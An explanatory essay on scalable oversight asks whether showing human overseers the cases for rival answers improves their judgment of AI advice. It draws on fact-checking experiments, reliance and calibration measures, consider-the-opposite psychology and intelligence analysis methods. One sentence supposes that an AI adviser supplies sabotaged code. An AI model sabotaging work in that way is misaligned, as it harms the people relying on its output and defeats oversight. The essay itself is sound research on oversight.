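# Showing human overseers the case for rival conclusions: does it improve their judgment of AI advice?

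## What is being proposed, and what would count as better oversight?

People now take advice from AI systems on questions they would struggle to settle alone, such as whether a statement is accurate, what a contract clause means or which diagnosis fits a set of symptoms. The overseer is the person who has to decide whether the advice is right. This job gets harder as the advice depends more on knowledge the overseer lacks. AI safety researchers call the general problem scalable oversight.

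One proposal for making oversight easier is for the AI system to set out the evidence for each plausible conclusion, without naming an answer, and leave the choice to the overseer. The idea is related to older ones in psychology and intelligence work. In a method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, intelligence analysts rate each piece of evidence against several explanations.

### The same claim shown three ways

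Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to mark claims as true or false, such as the claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. People had written the claims to fool other people, and workers with no help got only 59% right. The sources of help were Wikipedia and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, a model that newer ones have long since surpassed.

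In the recommendation format, a worker read one short paragraph in which ChatGPT said the claim was true, because Voyager 2, which flew past in August 1989, is the only spacecraft to have visited Neptune, and the planet has 14 known moons. In the both-sides format, the worker read a case for "true" beside a case for "false". The case for "false" was poor. It rested on proposals for future missions, presented as proof that more than one spacecraft had already visited, and on the claim that having 14 moons contradicts having more than 13. In the evidence-only format, the worker got ten long paragraphs from Wikipedia and no verdict. One described Voyager 2's route past the moons Nereid and Triton.

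The Neptune claim is true, and the hope behind the both-sides format is that anyone who reads the two cases side by side has a good chance of seeing which one is wrong. The argument for the format rests on two well-known biases, which *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) applies to oversight. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to signs that it isn't. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The two can compound each other, since an overseer may well assume that the system is competent and then read its explanation in that light. Workers in the fact-checking experiment often said that they went along with ChatGPT because its explanation looked convincing or because they knew nothing about the topic. Adding a case for the other answer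 gives such people something specific to check and leaves them without a single verdict to copy.

But a worker who sees two cases of equal standing no longer knows which one ChatGPT would have backed, and ChatGPT's own answer was right for 78% of the claims. The case for the wrong answer may also be well written. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins. ChatGPT argued for "true" by repeating that he ranks third and for "false" by stating that he ranks fifth, citing Wikipedia both times. Fifth was correct, but a reader couldn't tell that from the two paragraphs. Two cases also take more reading. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people fact-checked sentences from Google DeepMind's Gemini models at the company's request. The two-sided display had twice as much text as the next longest one, and the researchers suspect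 that some people disengaged and ignored it.

### Reliance, confidence and how to score them

Over-reliance means accepting the AI system's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting the answer when it is right, but researchers count these cases differently. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three approaches. Ten experiments looked only at the final decision, so a person who had reached the same wrong answer unaided still counted as over-relying. Ten others asked people to answer before seeing the advice, then checked whether they switched to right advice and resisted wrong advice. The remaining two looked at whether the technology's influence made decisions better or worse. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI system's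 recommendation when the human recommendation differs. Jain and colleagues count over-reliance only if people do worse with the assistant than without it on the items the assistant gets wrong.

The choice of measure affects how large over-reliance appears. When ChatGPT was wrong, workers who read its recommendation were wrong 65% of the time. Workers with no help were wrong on 51% of the same kind of claim, because the claims ChatGPT gets wrong tend to be hard for people too. Compared with working unaided, reading the recommendation raised the error rate by 14 percentage points.

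An overseer can also state a probability instead of answering yes or no. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgments that turn out correct. If someone is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. Giving 90% to a true statement scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, while giving 90% to a false one scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so confident mistakes worsen the score a lot.

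A good Brier score does not necessarily mean good oversight. If an adviser is right 75% of the time and an overseer gives every one of its answers a probability of 75%, the overseer is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of about 0.19, but has not caught a single error. In a similar result from Recchia and colleagues, people who had read arguments for both answers were about as accurate overall as those who had not read them, and more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Their Brier score was still worse by 0.046, probably because those who had not read both arguments deferred more confidently to a model that was usually right.

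### What a piece of evidence is worth

Bayes' rule states how far evidence should move a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 75% becomes odds of 3 to 1:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

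Suppose an adviser is right on three claims out of four, so the overseer starts with odds of 3:1 that its answer is right. She opens the source it cites and finds a passage that seems to contradict the answer. Suppose such passages turn up for 10% of the adviser's right answers, because sources are messy, and for 60% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.60, or one sixth, so the odds fall to 1:2, a probability of one third, and she should reject the answer. If the adviser were right 95% of the time, she would start at 19:1, and she should still accept the answer because the same passage would lower the odds only to about 3:1.

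Evidence is diagnostic when its likelihood ratio is far from 1. If the AI system could have argued equally well for a true answer or a false one, its argument has a ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's mind, however persuasive it feels. So the value of the both-sides format depends on whether cases for false answers tend to be visibly worse, which was true of the one about Neptune but not the one about Joe Torre.

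### Why catching more errors can lower accuracy

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, set out the bookkeeping for decisions with two possible answers. A final decision is correct in just two ways: the overseer accepts right advice or overrides wrong advice. Overall accuracy is the sum of the two. In the form that is handiest for comparing displays, this is

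overall accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·b

where p is the AI system's accuracy, a is the overseer's accuracy on the items the system gets right, and b is the overseer's accuracy on the items it gets wrong. Under-reliance is whatever a lacks of 100%, and over-reliance is whatever b lacks. If a display hides the system's own answer, a and b still refer to the items on which that answer would have been right or wrong.

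The fact-checking experiment illustrates the formula. With a recommendation, workers had a = 0.87 and b = 0.35. With both sides, they had a = 0.73 and b = 0.56. Seeing both sides raised accuracy by 21 points when the system was wrong, but the system was right on 78% of claims (p = 0.78). The formula therefore gives an overall accuracy of about 0.76 for the recommendation and 0.69 for both sides, so workers who saw both sides caught more of the system's errors but gave more wrong answers overall. (The reported figure for the recommendation is 0.74. Each worker saw only 20 of the 200 claims, so the share the system got wrong probably varied a little.)

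Changing the display improves overall accuracy only if the gain in b is more than p / (1 − p) times the loss in a. At p = 0.75 that ratio is 3, so a 4-point loss in a cancels a 12-point gain in b. At p = 0.95 it is 19, so a 1-point loss in a cancels a 19-point gain in b. These ratios match the prior odds in the example above because they also compare how often the adviser is right and wrong, with a 95% adviser giving 19 right answers for every wrong one.

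More accurate advisers also leave overseers less room to intervene. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that when an adviser's accuracy is p, an overseer who follows less than 2p − 1 of its advice must do worse than the adviser alone. That minimum is 40% for an adviser with 70% accuracy. For one with 95% accuracy it is 90%, so making more than one override in ten answers guarantees a worse result, however well the overseer chooses them.

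Accuracy can also rise without any improvement in judgment. Under the formula, people who can't tell right advice from wrong still become more accurate when they accept more of it, provided that the adviser is right more often than not. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with an AI adviser that was right on 75% of the listings. Some saw only its verdict. Others also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical specifications, with an explanation for each. Accuracy was 61.8% with the barest display and 66.9% with the fullest. But *a* rose from 67.8% to 77.4% while *b* fell from 43.8% to 35.4%, which means people agreed with the adviser more both when it was right and when it was wrong. If they had accepted every verdict, they would have scored 75%.

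A rough check for this is to add a and b. Someone who accepts 70% of all advice at random accepts 70% of the right answers and rejects 30% of the wrong ones, so a and b sum to 1. A sum above 1 suggests some ability to tell right advice from wrong. In the used-car experiment the sum hardly changed, from 1.12 to 1.13. In the fact-checking experiment it was 1.22 with a recommendation and 1.29 with both sides. The both-sides format may have made workers slightly better at telling true from false even as it made them less accurate, though with 16 workers per format the difference could easily be noise.

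All of this treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they often aren't. Rejecting sound code wastes someone's afternoon, while accepting sabotaged code may do damage with no obvious limit. If an accepted error does k times the harm of a rejected right answer, the break-even ratio shrinks by a factor of k, so with an adviser that is right 95% of the time and k = 19, it falls to one to one. Someone who mainly wants to catch rare and serious failures can reasonably prefer a display that lowers overall accuracy, but they should say so beforehand and report both a and b so that others can judge the trade-off.

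### Better than what?

An experimenter can compare assisted people with unaided people, with the AI system alone, or with a policy of accepting whatever the adviser says. Whether the assistance counts as a success often depends on the comparison chosen. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They got 55% right unaided and 71% with a chatbot's help, while the chatbot alone got 75%. The assistance therefore clearly improved on unaided work but fell slightly short of the chatbot alone.

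Deference usually scores the same as the AI system alone, since the adviser's recommendation is its own best answer. It is still a useful separate baseline, because any overseer can defer without effort, and an oversight method that can't beat deference has not yet justified the extra work. A slightly better strategy is for overseers to answer the questions they know and defer on the rest. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed data from Bowman and colleagues (2022), whose participants had outperformed both unaided people and the model, and concluded that this strategy may explain part of the success on factual questions. The strategy requires no skill at judging the model's arguments, and it stops helping once the model knows everything the overseer knows.

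Broader evidence suggests that people working with AI rarely outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better, the person or the AI. The shortfall came from cases where the AI was better than the person, in which the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Where the person was better, the combination outperformed the person alone by 0.46. One of the experiments used the same interface and the same AI accuracy, 73%, across different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with AI, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. In classifying birds, they were 81% accurate alone and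 90% accurate with AI. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

Those experiments mostly predate modern chatbots. The same researchers have since built an automated successor, reported in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers. In its October 2026 run, people working with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from the 171 comparisons that had also tested the AI by itself. Results vary enormously across experiments in both analyses, so the averages predict little about any particular display. Still, they make it unwise to assume that a person with a strong AI adviser will do better than the adviser alone.

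One way around this is to send people only the cases where they might do better than the AI. The fact-checking system that Jain and colleagues built was right on 87.7% of sentences, against 75.1% for unaided people. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the system was right on 60.5%, while the majority answer among several human raters was right on 71.3%. The break-even ratio for those sentences is about 1.5, compared with about 7 for the full set, so a display that does harm over the full set might still help on them.

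Experimenters also choose how accurate the adviser is, and many choose 50%. In consultancy, a common comparison in research on AI debate, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is often set to be wrong half the time. This gives researchers as many wrong answers to study as right ones; with a 95% adviser, a participant who answers 20 questions meets one error on average. But it changes what the experiment tests, because deference then scores only 50%, even if the model would do far better choosing its own answer, and the break-even ratio is 1. A display that lowers a by 4 points and raises b by 12 would raise overall accuracy by 4 points with a 50% adviser, leave it unchanged with a 75% adviser and lower it by about 3 points with a 95% adviser.

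We also can't simply take a and b from an experiment where the adviser is wrong half the time and put a higher p into the formula, because people respond to an adviser's track record. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work by Dunning and colleagues (2024) in which people soon relied too much on a highly capable AI agent and too little on a weak one. An overseer who expects to be misled half the time reads arguments warily. The both-sides format is largely meant to create that wariness in an overseer whose adviser is nearly always right.

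## Does making people consider the opposite improve their judgment?

Psychologists were testing a technique similar to the both-sides format, called considering the opposite, long before people took advice from AI systems. Participants usually had to supply the other side themselves, by writing down why their answer might be wrong or how events might have gone differently. This often reduces the specific bias the experimenters were targeting. But people can become less biased in this way without giving more correct answers, and many of the experiments didn't check whether answers were correct.

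### Less confident, but not clearly more accurate

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers chose an answer and stated how likely it was to be right, from 50% to 100%. They answered ten questions this way. For ten more, they first listed in a table all the reasons they could find for and against each answer, and rated the strength of each.

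On the ordinary questions they got 62.9% right and were 72.0% confident on average. With the table they got 66.9% right and were 69.7% confident, so their overconfidence fell from about 9 points to 3. Their Brier score improved from 0.246 to 0.209. (Guessing at random and always saying 50% would score 0.25.) The drop in confidence was statistically significant, but the gain in accuracy was not.

Everyone filled in the tables after the ordinary questions, so practice might have helped. A second experiment, with 200 volunteers, tested this and examined which part of the exercise mattered. This time people chose an answer, wrote only one or two reasons and then stated their confidence. Writing a reason for the chosen answer made no difference, which suggests that practice wasn't responsible and that people think of supporting reasons anyway. Writing a reason against it improved calibration,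 although accuracy rose only from 63.8% to 65.3%. Writing one reason of each kind brought no significant improvement. Another 44 people gave a reason for each answer before choosing, and that didn't help either.

This seems to be evidence against the both-sides format, which also puts one case next to another, but it is weaker than it looks. On the calibration index that Koriat and colleagues used, where lower is better, the score fell by 0.006 both among people who wrote only a contradicting reason and among people who wrote one reason of each kind. The improvement was significant in only one of the groups, but that doesn't show that the groups differed. Koriat and colleagues also noticed that when people wrote both reasons, the contradicting one often merely qualified the supporting one. An AI system that writes each case separately could avoid that.

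I worry more about what people did with their contrary reasons, but the data need some explanation because they come from the first experiment.

 

Confidence correlated 0.66 with the rated strength of the first reason for the chosen answer, but 0.00 with the strength of the first reason for the rejected one. People who had written down a strong argument for the other answer were, on average, as confident as people who hadn't thought of any. Koriat and colleagues infer that the exercise lowers confidence in general, while people still rely on supporting reasons to decide which answers to be surest of. An overseer needs to become more doubtful specifically about the answers that are wrong.

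A later report from the same research institute, *Categorical Confidence* (1983), raises the possibility that asking for contradicting reasons works partly as a hint. People may gather that the experimenter thinks they are too sure of themselves and lower their stated confidence. Overconfident people can improve their calibration this way without learning which of their answers are wrong.

### Which alternatives make a difference

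Asking people to consider the opposite seems to reduce bias more than asking them to be fair. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared the two in two experiments with 150 people in all. One tested how people take in new evidence on social issues, where they tend to accept findings that suit them and look for flaws in the rest, and the other tested how people check their impressions of someone's personality. Considering the opposite reduced bias more, whether people were explicitly told to do it or the materials brought the opposite possibility to mind. A likely reason is that someone can sincerely try to be fair and still not think of the evidence they are missing.

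Considering an alternative can help even when it isn't the exact opposite. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, started from the finding that explaining why something might happen makes it seem more likely. They gave 307 students case histories of a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter, which showed no relationship between risk-taking and job performance. Students then rated the relationship from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 meaning none. The average rating was 10.1 among students who had first explained why risk-takers might make good firefighters, and 5.9 among those who had explained why they might make bad ones. Among students who had explained two different relationships, the average was between 8.2 and 8.9, whichever two they explained.

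Hirt and Markman count this as successful debiasing because students who had explained nothing gave 8.2. The second explanation undid a bias that the first had created, but it didn't bring answers to 7, the value that fitted the case histories. The students may have been drawing on their own beliefs about firefighting, so 8.2 isn't necessarily a mistake. Still, the experiment doesn't show that giving both explanations led to better judgments than giving none.

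In another experiment, 548 students predicted the result of a football game between two fictional schools. Explaining a narrow win and then a convincing win by the same team was enough to remove the bias, even though the students still mostly remembered facts that favoured that team. Hirt and Markman think that explaining a second outcome makes people realise the result is hard to predict, and that they then consider further possibilities on their own.

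However, the alternative's plausibility matters. In their last experiment, 115 baseball fans estimated how likely the Montreal Expos were to win their seven-team division in 1993. Some fans first explained how the Expos might win, and some of these then explained how another team might. The Florida Marlins were a brand-new team that nobody expected to do well.

| What fans explained before predicting | Average probability of an Expos win |
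|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| Expos win | 69% |
| Expos win, then Cardinals win | 45% |
| Expos win, then Cubs win | 51% |
| Expos win, then a win by another team of their choice | 45% |
| Expos win, then Marlins win | 64% |

The Marlins result counts against the idea that considering alternatives works only as a hint to be less confident, since the same hint should have worked with any team. It also suggests that people can tell a poor alternative from a good one when they build the case themselves and know something about the subject. In the both-sides format, overseers must do the same with cases written by an AI system, often on subjects they don't know.

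### Asking for too many reasons

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) found that asking people for many contrary reasons can increase hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once the outcome is known, that it was likely all along. In the study, 79 students read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who weren't told who had won gave either side a 48% chance on average. Those who were told the winner, and had to say what they would otherwise have thought, gave that side 58%. The figure was 54% among students who also had to list two ways the other side could have won, which was not significantly lower, and 68% among those who had to list ten.

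Students asked to list ten alternatives managed just under nine on average. Their median difficulty rating was 6 out of 7, compared with 3 for those asked to list two. Sanna and colleagues argue that people take the difficulty of imagining other outcomes as evidence that few were possible. An earlier experiment with 56 students had shown a similar pattern. *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (Sanna and Schwarz, 2003) supports this explanation with findings about a football game and the 2000 US presidential election. Listing twelve alternatives increased the bias, except among people who blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge, for whom the trend was towards less bias.

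These experiments were small, with about 20 students per group in the one on the war. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, even contracting the brow muscles while considering other outcomes increased the bias. That result is surprising enough to need independent replication. But the general pattern also appears outside hindsight. Other researchers found that people held a discredited belief more firmly after listing many reasons for the alternative than after listing a few.

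The backfire effect is compatible with the benefits Koriat and colleagues found, because it seems to come from demanding more reasons than people can easily think of. Koriat's volunteers had to look for every reason they could find, but they had no quota and wrote about three per question. In a later review, Roese and Vohs (2012) still recommend considering other causal explanations to reduce hindsight bias.

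### Do professionals benefit?

Most of these experiments used students, who had little at stake and often little knowledge. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested the technique on 60 car mechanics and dealers. They were studying anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have just heard. An experimenter showed each expert a ten-year-old Opel Kadett, suggested one of two prices (about 2,800 or 5,000 German marks) and asked what the car was worth. Before answering, half of the experts had to give arguments against the suggested price.

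Without that question, experts who heard the high price valued the car at 3,563 marks on average, and those who heard the low price valued it at 2,520. With the question, the averages were 3,130 and 2,783, so the gap shrank from 1,043 marks to 347. But the question didn't make both groups more accurate. An independent expert had estimated that the owner could sell the car to a dealer for 3,300 marks or buy it from one for 4,500. Arguing against the low price moved the average towards this range, while arguing against the high price moved it from inside the range to just below it.

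Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge in a note that considering the opposite can distort an accurate judgment. In a second experiment, with 31 students, listing arguments moved estimates in the direction the arguments supported, regardless of the anchor. This is a problem for an overseer whose adviser is usually right, because arguing against the advice will often mean arguing against the correct answer. The car experiment had only 15 experts per group. Later experiments have contradicted the theory of anchoring behind the experiment, and attempts to replicate some related findings have failed.

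Results from other professions are mixed. Asking lawyers to list reasons why they might not achieve their goals in a case did not improve their calibration. Arkes and colleagues (1988) found that neuropsychologists were less prone to hindsight bias after giving a reason for each possible diagnosis in a case. But resisting hindsight bias is different from reaching the right diagnosis, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether considering other diagnoses helps a clinician who doesn't yet know the answer.

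In a field study, Sellier and colleagues (2019) found that people who had played training games about bias made better decisions in a case exercise, apparently because they did less to confirm their first hypothesis. But the games combined warnings about bias with personalised feedback and a lot of practice, so we can't tell from this result how much a prompt to consider the opposite would achieve alone.

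### Why naming a possibility makes it seem more likely

The baseball fans who gave no explanation put the Expos' chance at 46%, although on average they ranked the Phillies slightly higher. Giving the Phillies 46% as well would have left only 8% for the other five teams, several of which they ranked as reasonable contenders. People often neglect possibilities that a question doesn't mention.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain this by proposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. When someone weighs a hypothesis H against an alternative A,

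judged probability of H = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s stands for support, the strength of the evidence that the person sees for a hypothesis as described. A description that lists specific possibilities tends to gather more support than a vague one that covers the same ground. This is the unpacking effect, and intelligence analysts show it too.

Suppose a machine has stopped for one of four reasons, each with one unit of support. Someone who compares a broken belt with each of the other three reasons gives it a probability of 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. If the question mentions only a broken belt, the same person may give "something else" two units of support instead of three. The belt's probability is then 1 / (1 + 2), or 33%. If we ask about each cause this way, the four answers add up to 133%, when they should add up to 100% because exactly one cause must be right.

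Doctors make the same mistake. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 physicians and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates added up to 164%: 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that.

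With only two possibilities the problem largely disappears, because neither leaves a vague remainder. When 149 medical students judged the same patient, half gave him a 78% chance of surviving his hospital stay and the other half gave him a 21% chance of dying during it, for a total of 99%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found exceptions in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, where some pairs added up to more than 100% and others to less. Still, the general pattern suggests that showing the cases for "true" and "false" is less exposed to the unpacking effect than listing possible diagnoses.

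The effect persists even when the probabilities must add up to 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues told 59 hospital doctors about a young woman with abdominal pain and asked for probabilities that totalled 100%. Doctors who saw two named diagnoses and "none of the above" gave "none of the above" 50%. Others saw three more diagnoses by name, and gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, got 31% on the shorter list and 16% on the longer one. An AI system that chooses which hypotheses to list can therefore shift an overseer's probabilities before it has argued for any of them.

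A longer list can also change what people do. Medical students read a description of a woman with a fever and headache who had long taken steroids for lupus. When the description named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% of them recommended a brain scan. When it also named four other conditions, including bleeding around the brain, 32% did. The longer list could have helped if students had overlooked something serious, but the experiment doesn't show whether the extra scans were justified. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest that listing alternatives could reduce overconfidence, though they didn't test whether doing so makes diagnoses more accurate.

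### Writing the other case or reading it

An AI system that presents rival cases supplies the opposing reasons that participants in most of these experiments had to think of themselves. This has some advantages. People are bad at arguing against themselves. Of the 66 volunteers whom Koriat and colleagues asked for a contradicting reason, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting ones. Reading a list of reasons is also easier than writing one, so it shouldn't trigger the backfire effect if that effect comes from the difficulty of thinking of reasons.

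But the difficulty of constructing an argument can be informative. A baseball fan who struggles to explain how the Marlins could win has learned something about their chances. A language model can write a fluent argument for the Marlins, and a reader who doesn't follow baseball may find it as convincing as one for the Cubs. She then has to judge the argument without the clue she would have got from trying to construct it herself.

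There is some direct evidence that generating alternatives works better than being given them. Hirt and Markman describe an experiment by Koehler (1994) in which some people came up with their own hypotheses before making predictions, while others evaluated a set prepared by the experimenter. Those who came up with their own considered more alternatives and were less overconfident. However, the experiment compared ways of getting hypotheses, and the result may not hold for arguments about two fixed answers. Lord and colleagues also reduced bias with materials that brought the opposite to mind, so people don't always have to come up with the alternative unaided.

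People are also suspicious of other people's arguments when they disagree with the conclusion. Edwards and Smith (1996) propose that people who encounter an argument against their beliefs look for ways to undermine it, and report two experiments that support this. People may scrutinize a reason less if they came up with it themselves. Still, contrary information can change minds. In a survey experiment on the minimum wage, information against raising it clearly reduced support for an increase among people with moderate views, though the effect was weaker and less certain among those with extreme views.

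How far this applies to AI advice depends on whether the overseer already has an opinion. Someone checking a claim about an unfamiliar subject may have no belief to defend, unless she has to give her own answer first. She may read both cases with an open mind, but she also knows less about the subject, so she is less able to find the flaw in either.

Writing explanations can also lead people to think of alternatives they weren't given. In the firefighter experiment, students who had explained two relationships often mentioned a third when they justified their ratings, while students who had explained only one tended to stick to it. Reading two finished cases may not prompt people to look for a third. If the AI system left out the right answer, the unpacking effect will probably lead the overseer to give that answer too little weight.

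## How does the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses work, and is its scoring sound?

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is probably the best-known procedure for weighing rival conclusions. Analysts first list every reasonable explanation, before judging any of them, to try to avoid leaving out the right one. Comparing rival cases won't help much if the right answer isn't among them. Even when it is, ACH's scoring rule can rank the conclusions in the wrong order.

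### Where the method came from

Richards Heuer devised ACH at the CIA. According to *Remembering Richards J Heuer* (2018), an obituary in the agency's journal, a neighbour suggested that he join a unit developing methods for political analysis and forecasting. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic* (Pope and Jøsang, 2005) dates ACH to the mid- to late 1970s, but Intel Today's *Remembering CIA Psychologist Richards "Dick" J. Heuer Jr* (2025) links it to an inter-agency course on deception in 1984.

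*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles that Heuer wrote for CIA colleagues between 1978 and 1986. Its chapter on the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, says that most analysts picked the answer that seemed most likely, looked for evidence that supported it and stopped once they had found some. They often failed to notice that the same evidence fitted other answers too. Even analysts who knew their subject well had this habit, which Heuer wanted to change. According to the book's introduction, Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's analysis from 1993 to 1996, read many of the agency's published papers and judged that about a third of those meant to help policymakers had no discernible argument for their judgments, and another third had a flawed one.

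ACH spread after two much larger failures, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken belief before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Both led to reviews of how intelligence agencies reasoned. A 2004 law required US agencies to use structured techniques, and Britain made similar reforms. By 2005 the CIA's basic training for new analysts included a unit on alternative analysis, the family of methods to which ACH belongs. A 2009 US government handbook described ACH as highly effective for large amounts of data but cited no evidence, and later trials have mostly been disappointing.

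The research organisation RAND reviewed a limited sample of American intelligence publications and found that only a minority used structured techniques. Those that did covered a broader range of outcomes than the others, although the logic behind the techniques wasn't always clear. Niemoczynski (2025), in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, argues for a different style of reasoning but notes that Heuer's ideas remain widely influential.

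### The eight steps

Suppose a newspaper has published a confidential government report, and an analyst has to work out how the newspaper got it.

Analysts first list the possible explanations, preferably in a group whose members have different backgrounds. An employee may have leaked the report, an outsider may have hacked into the office's network, or someone may have emailed the report to the wrong address. Heuer recommends considering more hypotheses when the uncertainty or the stakes are higher, but warns that more than seven may be unmanageable. He also tells analysts not to drop a hypothesis merely because nothing supports it yet, since an opponent who is good at deception may leave little sign of it.

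In the second step, analysts list the evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis, including their own assumptions. They also ask what they would expect to see if each hypothesis were true, and whether any of it is missing. For example, an army about to attack has to make certain preparations, so the absence of those preparations is evidence against an attack.

In the third step, analysts draw up a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, then rate how consistent each item is with each hypothesis. Heuer thinks this may be the most important step, because it makes analysts compare each item with every hypothesis before moving on to the next. He illustrates it with invented evidence about whether Iraq would retaliate after the US bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement didn't help distinguish between the hypotheses,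 because he might say the same thing whatever he intended. Longer or more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents were diagnostic, because they were more likely if Iraq was planning to retaliate.

Fourth, analysts refine the matrix. They may reword, add or merge hypotheses, and they move evidence that doesn't help distinguish between the hypotheses to a separate list. The fact that the published report is genuine would go on that list, because all three explanations of the leak predict it equally well.

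In the fifth step, analysts draw tentative conclusions by working down each column and trying to disprove each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely, and the one with the most is probably the least likely. In the sixth, they go back to the few items of evidence that drive this result and ask what would happen if those were wrong, misleading or open to another reading.

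Seventh, they report how likely each hypothesis is, not only the favourite. Heuer points out that "probably true" could mean anything from 55% to 85%, so a reader may need to plan for the alternatives. Finally, they name future events that would change their minds. For example, if documents from a second government office appeared online, the hacking explanation would seem more likely. Naming such events beforehand makes it harder to explain them away later.

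### The same evidence, scored two ways

Heuer let analysts choose their own symbols. A common scale runs from +2 for highly consistent to −2 for highly inconsistent, with 0 for neutral or irrelevant. To get the inconsistency score, the analyst adds up the negative ratings and ignores the rest.

The matrix below uses invented evidence about the leaked report. Each percentage is the probability of that item of evidence if the hypothesis were true, assuming that +2 means 80%, +1 means 60%, 0 means 40%, −1 means 20% and −2 means 5%. The percentages are only for the comparison with Bayes' rule and don't affect the ACH score.

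| Evidence | Staff leak | Hacking | Misdirected email |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newspaper received only this report | +2 (80%) | 0 (40%) | +2 (80%) |
| Its article quotes remarks from a private meeting | +2 (80%) | 0 (40%) | −2 (5%) |
| It published days before a vote on the subject | +2 (80%) | +1 (60%) | −1 (20%) |
| Network logs show no sign of a break-in | +2 (80%) | 0 (40%) | +2 (80%) |
| Its copy is an early draft, deleted from the office's files months ago | −2 (5%) | −1 (20%) | −2 (5%) |
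| **Inconsistency score** | **−2** | **−1** | **−5** |
| **Probability by Bayes' rule, starting from equal odds** | **72%** | **27%** | **1%** |

ACH favours hacking because hacking has the score closest to zero. The five items of evidence are rated {0, 0, 1, 0, −1} for hacking and {2, 2, 2, 2, −2} for a staff leak, so ACH favours hacking even though four of the five items fit a staff leak better.

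To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply the probabilities in each column, assuming that the items are independent once we know which hypothesis is true. The products are about 0.0205 for a staff leak, 0.0077 for hacking and 0.0003 for a misdirected email. If all three hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, dividing each product by the sum of the three gives the percentages in the last row. A staff leak is now the most likely explanation, at odds of about 2.7 to 1 over hacking.

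The draft counts against a staff leak more than against hacking in both methods, but the methods differ on the other four items. Three of them are twice as probable under a staff leak as under hacking, and the timing of the article is a third more probable. Together, the four items favour a staff leak by almost 11 to 1, which outweighs the draft's 4 to 1 in favour of hacking. They don't affect the ACH comparison, because none of them received a minus under either hypothesis.

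ACH does count some supporting evidence. The quotation from the private meeting supports a staff leak over a misdirected email, and the scores reflect this by giving the email explanation a −2. But this kind of support doesn't show up in the scores when the rival explanation makes the evidence only somewhat less likely. This favors vague hypotheses that predict nothing in particular, because they can score 0 repeatedly without being penalized. Bayes' rule would penalize them each time another hypothesis gave the evidence a higher probability.

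### Why Heuer counted only the minuses

Heuer took his rule from the idea that science advances by eliminating hypotheses. Evidence that fits a hypothesis can't prove it, however much there is, because the same evidence may fit another hypothesis. But a single item that contradicts a hypothesis may be enough to reject it. Heuer also wanted to counter confirmation bias. Anyone can compile a long list of facts consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis, and counting pluses would reward an analyst for doing that.

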